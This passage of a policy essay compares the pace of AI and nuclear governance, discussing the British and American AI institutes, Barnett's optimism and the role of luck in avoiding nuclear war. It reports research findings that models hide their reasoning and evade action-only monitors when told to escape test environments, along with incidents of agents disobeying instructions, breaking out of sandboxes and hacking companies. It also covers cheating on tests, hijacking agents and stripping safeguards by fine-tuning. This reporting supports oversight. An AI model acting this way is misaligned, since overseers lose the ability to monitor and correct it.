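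In December 2026 the institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that people are losing some of their ability to oversee frontier models. Developers and testers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, but newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. In one test, the institute told models to escape from weak simulated computer environments, and recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute concluded that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

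This is bad news for every company that relies on such monitoring to argue that its models are safe. The institute depends on those companies for access, and had already lost that access once in the autumn, but it published anyway. That decision is hard to explain if the institute is simply drifting from its purpose.

The evidence is incomplete because outsiders can see what the institute publishes, but not what it tells companies privately or agrees to leave out. The change is also a loss for people who think discrimination by AI is a serious danger, even if the institute has become no friendlier to industry. On balance, Britain kept the institute's purpose while narrowing its remit in some areas and widening it in others.

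### The American centre

The official text is much worse for the American centre. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's first role as being "industry’s primary point of contact" in the government. The centre must also test for "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other governments.

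The last of these is a promotional duty, since the centre is supposed to help American companies avoid foreign rules, whether or not those rules improve safety. If officials read the word "demonstrable" strictly, the centre could also leave out dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, such as a model that escapes human control. Early testing is meant to find such dangers before they do harm.

The centre's stated priorities match the text. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas. The first was to support AI adoption throughout the American economy, and the second was to make other countries readier to adopt American AI. The other three concerned competition with China, secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. The centre was also planning evaluation projects to lower the barriers to using AI in healthcare, finance and education. According to NIST's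 news list, a consortium that NIST founded in 2024 to support the old safety institute now focuses on "AI innovation and adoption".

But the same slides describe a good deal of ordinary safety work. The centre was testing models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. It had built an automated system for finding ways to hijack AI agents, and had published research on how agents cheat in tests. The government taskforce it leads on national security testing had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. When the old institute set up that taskforce in November 2024, it already listed "American leadership in AI development" among its aims, so the promotional language was in use before President Trump returned to office.

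Findings about Chinese models cannot settle whether the centre is independent. According to the slides, the centre's hijacking tests show how much more vulnerable those models are than American ones. That may well be true and useful to buyers, but it also suits American developers. A critical report on an American company's newest model would be a better test of the centre's independence, but the administration reportedly stopped such reports.

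However, secrecy is not the same as promotion. The administration may be hiding test results because they would help attackers, and the centre may be passing serious warnings to the intelligence agencies, but outsiders can't check either possibility. Decisions about secrecy also seem to come from above the centre. For example, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release papers on the new testing framework, according to The Information.

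The American centre's official duties and priorities have therefore drifted, but its technical work has probably drifted much less. The centre has also lost some of its independence, which may prove a bigger problem than the drift. If its testers found something alarming in an American model today, the public would have to rely on the White House to disclose it.

### Does a security label keep these bodies alive?

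Defenders of the new names reply that the American institute might easily have closed in early 2025, because Republicans had come to associate "AI safety" with censorship and left-wing politics. It survived as a centre for standards, innovation and national security, and later signed testing agreements with three more companies. According to an Associated Press story on ABC News, some people think that moving closer to the White House could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

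The British experience supports part of this. A security institute can ask for classified knowledge and for help from the intelligence services, and the British one has stayed well funded under its new name. In the United States, the security label has kept the centre open, but its allocation is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. IFP, a think tank in Washington, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million to carry out the tasks in the administration's AI plan. IFP argues for the increase in military terms, noting that $84 million is about the price of one F-35A fighter.

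The AEC shows the risk in this strategy. For 28 years, its weapons work brought it money and political protection, but also secrecy, and its leaders learned to treat public criticism as a threat. A regulator less dependent on military work might have had less money but been more honest about reactor accidents.

A security label also suits work on attacks by terrorists or foreign states better than work on accidents inside an American company, since the company is supposed to be on the government's side. But the British institute has studied both under its new name. Ministers and officials choose which dangers to study, and they can change their minds without passing a law.

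### What drift does to the dates

A timeline should include both a body's founding date and the date of any later change that fails these tests. For the US AI centre, the later date is June 2025, when helping industry became part of its official job, 19 months after Vice-President Harris announced the centre.

Applying the same rule to nuclear governance changes the result far more. The earlier tables list the AEC as a strong regulator that took charge 1.4 years after Hiroshima. If we count only bodies with no duty to promote nuclear power, the first American one was the NRC, which opened 29.5 years after Hiroshima and more than 20 years after Congress allowed private reactors. The British AI institute is weak, but its lag would still be less than a year.

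A strict version of the rule would also exclude some of the strongest AI bodies. The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act, but the European Commission also made it responsible for encouraging the development and use of trustworthy AI in Europe. South Korea's law combines both duties and gives one ministry much of the work. Neither body has yet had to choose publicly between the two duties over a frontier model, as the AEC did over the Fermi reactor two years after it gained its second duty.

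## What the speed of institution-building says about AI risk

Even after allowing for weak powers and changes of purpose, AI governance has moved faster than nuclear governance did on some measures. A lead like that can look like a reason to worry less about AI. Set out in steps, the reasoning goes:

1. Governments built nuclear institutions slowly. The IAEA took 12 years to start work, and the NPT took more than 24 to enter into force.
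2. The world avoided nuclear war all the same.
3. Governments are building AI institutions faster.
4. So they will probably keep the risks of AI under control too.

The conclusion depends on two claims that are not on the list. The first is that the nuclear institutions helped to prevent a nuclear war, and the second is that building AI institutions faster than those were built is fast enough for AI.

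### Barnett's case for optimism

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, made a more careful case in 2023 without relying on nuclear history. Many accounts of how AI could end in disaster assume that society will ignore the danger until it is too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of that danger, argued in 2017 that no event would ever make it obvious to everyone that it was time to act.

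Barnett thought the first year after ChatGPT had already disproved this. Prominent scientists had warned of extinction, Congress had held a hearing on AI risk, Britain had hosted a summit and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. This happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy. Barnett expected the pattern to continue, partly because people often plan ahead and listen to experts. He also expected models to improve visibly over several years, which would give researchers time to demonstrate what could go wrong.

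He also estimated a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt AI safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. His examples included testing a model in a simulation, altering its weights and then questioning it, using a second model as a lie detector, and examining the first model's internal workings for hidden motives.

Barnett warned against complacency and did not promise that such tests would catch every deception. He worried more about hasty, badly designed rules than about a lack of rules. One of his examples was a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to get around copy protection and that some people think discouraged encryption research.

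### The retreat of 2025

Barnett expected rules to become stricter as models became more capable, but for a while they became looser. President Trump revoked the executive order that Barnett had cited, and *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) found a similar shift in many other places.

The G7 published a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, but a statement it issued on AI in 2025 did not contain the word "safety". At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, AI companies signed a promise to protect elections. It expired at the end of that year, and nobody at the next conference tried to replace it. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. Colorado's governor signed one of the main state AI laws in 2024 but later endorsed a federal ban on such laws.

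Kraus puts much of the responsibility on the Trump administration, but France had changed its position before Trump returned to office. In late 2023, eighteen months after proposing to extend the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for them. By then France had an AI company of its own, Mistral. One of Mistral's founders, a former minister, warned that the cost of complying with the Act could kill the company.

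ChatGPT therefore frightened governments, as Barnett observed, but it also gave them an industry to protect. Some safety work continued despite the retreat, including new state laws and joint tests by the AI institutes, though Kraus considered such work increasingly the exception.

### The revival of 2026

By early 2026 there was some evidence that the retreat had limits. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay on the state of AI safety, pointed out that most government institutes and company safety teams still existed and that many had grown. It also suggested that rapid progress had made the dangers easier to take seriously. Anthropic, for example, had held back a model called Mythos because people might use it to exploit software vulnerabilities.

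Public attention surged in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Coxon's post had 170 million views within days (Smith, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, 2026). At about the same time, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments that the Atlantic Council discusses in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). The White House accord, the Paris Call and the stronger federal bills followed within three months.

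This burst of activity came partly in response to real incidents. *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) describes a string of reports about AI agents that disobeyed instructions, broke out of secure environments and hacked into companies, though Hyams sits on the board of a political fund that supports AI rules. The incidents fit Barnett's prediction that visible failures would push governments to act. They fit less well with his claim that society responds before harm occurs, although the harm so far has been small compared with what he had in mind.

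His forecast still has eight years left. California's law comes closest to fulfilling it, because it requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but it does not prescribe any test for deception. Passing such a law may also be easier than designing a test that keeps working. The British institute found in December that newer models are harder to monitor, so a test that works today could miss a lot of deception by 2035.

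Barnett was right that society would pay attention. The three years since suggest that this attention comes and goes with elections, incidents and commercial interests, but a model that can deceive its testers would need constant monitoring.

### How little survival proves

The world could easily have avoided nuclear war even if the danger was high. Suppose the chance of nuclear war was 1% every year. (This figure is only an illustration, and the real risk rose and fell.) Over the 27 years from Hiroshima to the SALT I agreement, the chance of at least one war would have been:

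1 − 0.99²⁷ ≈ 24%

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is only weak evidence that the risk was low. If the risk had been 1% a year, the world would still have had a 76% chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 27 years to 1972. If good institutions had cut the risk to 0.1% a year, that chance would have been 97%. Someone who began by thinking the two levels of risk equally likely should therefore be only 56% confident in the lower one after those 27 years, and 68% confident after the 81 years to 2026.

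Researchers have tried to estimate the real figure. *Less Hollywood, more car crash*, from CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge University, collects several estimates, including those by Martin Hellman, Anthony Barrett and colleagues, and Carl Lundgren. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combines historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters. The last column below shows what each yearly figure would imply over 27 years if it stayed constant.

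| Estimate | Yearly chance | Chance over 27 years |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman: a crisis like Cuba's leads to nuclear war | 0.02% to 0.5% | 0.5% to 13% |
| Barrett and colleagues: US–Russian nuclear war | 0.001% to 7% | 0.03% to 86% |
| Lundgren: any nuclear war | Over 1% | Over 24% |
| Rethink Priorities: US–Russian nuclear war | 0.38% | 10% |
| Rethink Priorities: any nuclear war | 1.1% | 26% |

Barrett and colleagues' range is so wide that it rules out almost nothing. Hellman explains that part of the difficulty is that engineers assessing a nuclear power station can usually treat a cooling pump as either working or broken, whereas a political crisis can be more or less severe in countless ways.

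The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows the role luck could play. While the US Navy dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, two of the submarine's three senior officers wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at an American aircraft carrier. The third, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Nautilus recounts the episode and quotes Dean Acheson, whose committee had drafted the first American plan for international control, crediting "plain dumb luck" for the peaceful end of the crisis. The IAEA, which carried out its first inspection that year, played no part in Arkhipov's decision, and the Washington–Moscow hotline did not exist yet.

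Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during the Cuban crisis, also thought both sides had been lucky. Donald Rumsfeld, who later held the same job, credited resolve and courage for the outcome of the Cold War. In *Luck in war*, Hatfield compares the two views and concludes that luck at least helped shape how the Cuban crisis ended.

Other writers suspect that the danger was never as great as people feared. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* argues that American policies against the spread of nuclear weapons look out of proportion to the threat. It accepts that they may have prevented a tragedy and that this would be hard to prove or disprove. But if the world avoided disaster because the danger was small, or because it was lucky, the nuclear institutions don't deserve the credit, and their slow arrival tells us little about how soon AI institutions are needed.

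### Faster than a slow precedent

Even if the nuclear institutions did keep the peace, the pace of AI governance could still be too slow. If a model that could help a small group start a pandemic appeared five years after ChatGPT, an international agency founded eight years after ChatGPT would come three years too late, even though it took four years less to establish than the IAEA.

Delay may also do more harm with AI. An inspector who first visited a reactor ten years after it opened could still count the fuel and monitor it from then on. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. Users can also remove its safeguards cheaply by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data). An agency founded after such a release could not recall that model, though it could still control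 later ones.

More safety work does not always reduce risk. Hatz cites a study by Stafford and colleagues that modelled races to develop a technology and found that investing in safety can increase the danger by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. A government institute could have a similar effect if companies used its tests to justify an earlier release. Nobody has shown that this is happening, but the possibility is a reason not to count every new institute as a reduction in risk.

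### The case that the comparison condemns AI governance

The same history can also support the opposite conclusion. By January 1947, the United States had a single body that could inspect, license and stop nuclear work nationwide. Four years after ChatGPT's release, no AI body has comparable powers, even though AI has grown at least as fast as nuclear technology did by several measures. On this view, the AI institutes and summits distract from the lack of a regulator with such powers.

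*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) supports much of this. It finds that most AI governance stops at transparency, sorting risks into categories, or voluntary restraint, and that few measures are meant to limit the development of frontier models. It describes an enforceable agreement between the two leading countries as unlikely. The United States does not want to constrain its own industry, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods.

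The paper came out in March 2026, before the EU AI Office gained its main powers and before the stronger bills in Congress. But none of those measures would create binding obligations between the United States and China.

The harsh verdict is correct about legal power, but it goes too far if it assumes that a body like the AEC made the world safe. The AEC could stop an American company from making plutonium without permission, but it had no power over the Soviet Union, and its job included making more bombs. An American AI agency with the same powers and the same duty to stay ahead might build dangerous systems faster.

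People who cite nuclear history to praise or condemn AI governance tend to assume that nuclear governance worked. If luck played a large part in avoiding nuclear war, it is not very reassuring that AI governance is being built faster, nor would a slower pace in itself be the problem.

### Cooper's warning

Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, used the comparison differently in July 2026. Her essay *Britain's place in the new world order* (2026) listed AI with war and climate change among the growing threats to the country. She argued that international agreement on nuclear weapons came only after Hiroshima had shown the world their power. "We cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before we act," she wrote, in a passage that Stan quotes.

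The UK foreign secretary, who has since left the post, wanted the United States and China to take part in any agreement and expected AI to dominate foreign policy within two years. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns World Cannot Wait for 'AI Hiroshima'* reports that she also wanted Britain to use its "convening power" to build a consensus on safety.

Cooper treats the nuclear timetable as a failure to avoid, which is a better use of the history than treating it as a target to beat. Her argument doesn't depend on which field moved faster. But the history is more discouraging than she suggests. The UN talks on international control began within a year of Hiroshima and still failed, so a catastrophe was not enough to produce an agreement. Governments may find it even harder to agree about a disaster that has not happened.

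Wilkinson and colleagues are more pessimistic, because in later cases politicians acted only after a crisis. The Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986 led to international rules on nuclear safety, the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks, and the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 led governments to strengthen their cybersecurity agencies. Experts had already understood the dangers of reactors and banks for years before these crises. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore expect that rapid progress on AI governance may have to wait for a crisis, and they advise governments to prepare for one. Governments could draft treaties in advance, agree on how to shut down a dangerous model, and give the AI institutes a formal role in emergencies.

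Early institutions can be useful even when they have few legal powers. In the cases that Wilkinson and colleagues studied, governments responded best when they could build on existing organisations, expertise and monitoring. An institute that cannot compel anyone today might still supply the people and tests that a government needs when a crisis begins. That is probably the best reason to think the institutes' early creation matters.

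The plan works only if people can recognise and recover from the first major AI disaster, as they did with Chernobyl and the banking crisis. That might not be possible if a model escaped human control.

### Those who reject the comparison

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in their 2025 article for AI Frontiers, think nuclear weapons are the wrong comparison for AI because AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear technology matters in world politics mainly as a weapon. They add that AI has no ingredient that governments can lock away as they can plutonium. Even tight controls on advanced chips have failed to stop smuggling, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

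Their third difference bears most directly on timing. Even an old and crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, so a state either has that power or lacks it. The advantage a country gets from AI depends on how good its systems are compared with others'. AI may therefore have no equivalent of a country's first bomb test, and no single deadline for institutions to meet.

Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that already set standards for particular uses, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines and medical devices, and the International Civil Aviation Organization. If they are right, a list of new institutions understates what governments are doing about AI. No agency was ready to regulate fission in 1945, whereas many regulators could already deal with AI in hospitals, aircraft and banks when ChatGPT appeared.

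That is a good point about ordinary uses of AI, but it is less convincing about frontier models, because no regulator of medicines or aircraft is responsible for checking what a model can do before its developer trains or releases it. Horowitz and Kahn also concede that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its first owner a lasting advantage. In that case AI would have a threshold after all. They regard the idea as unproven, which was fair in June 2025, but a government that waits for proof may not have enough time left to prepare.

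In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) accepts part of the analogy. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can make a decision about a model that eventually harms millions of people. Gibbons finds the comparison useful as a warning about leaving so much to one person. However, a missile kills directly, while a model does damage later, when people misuse it.

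Gibbons objects mainly that nuclear analogies steer policy in the wrong direction. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and a few months later the US energy secretary called the competition "Manhattan Project 2". Nuclear analogies are thus used by people who want to build AI faster as well as by those who want to control it. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers, and a race would leave it with less.

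The historian Adam Tooze makes a broader objection in *Against historic normalization* (2026), arguing that people who turn to history in uncertain times tend to choose stories with a reassuring end, such as an arms race that leaders managed. The optimistic argument about AI institutions fits this description closely. Tooze also repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Governments that want to slow AI down risk a market crash, an obstacle Truman's government did not face.

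### What one case can teach

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that use the analogy between AI and nuclear technology and found that researchers often used it for purposes that did not require a close resemblance. Hatz therefore disagrees with the many critics who assume the analogy can teach something only if the two technologies are closely alike.

Some writers on AI have borrowed concepts from nuclear strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of "mutual assured destruction", in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. In their version, "mutual assured AI malfunction", rival states hold back from seeking dominance through AI because each could sabotage the other's systems. Others have drawn warnings from nuclear history. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for instance, suggests that rivals will reject any agreement that seems to lock in one country's lead.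 A third group has used the radical proposals of the 1940s to show that serious people once considered handing a whole technology to an international body, which makes similar ideas for AI easier to discuss.

Learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful, because it may save governments several years of trying to copy that policy. Hatz adds that AI changes so quickly that which part of nuclear history is most relevant may change before researchers finish studying it.

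None of these uses involves predicting how AI will turn out. Having only one nuclear case is a much bigger problem for prediction, because the optimistic argument depends on an estimate of how much safer the world becomes when institutions are built sooner. There is only one nuclear timetable and one outcome, so nobody can calculate whether founding the IAEA in 1950 would have made nuclear war less likely.
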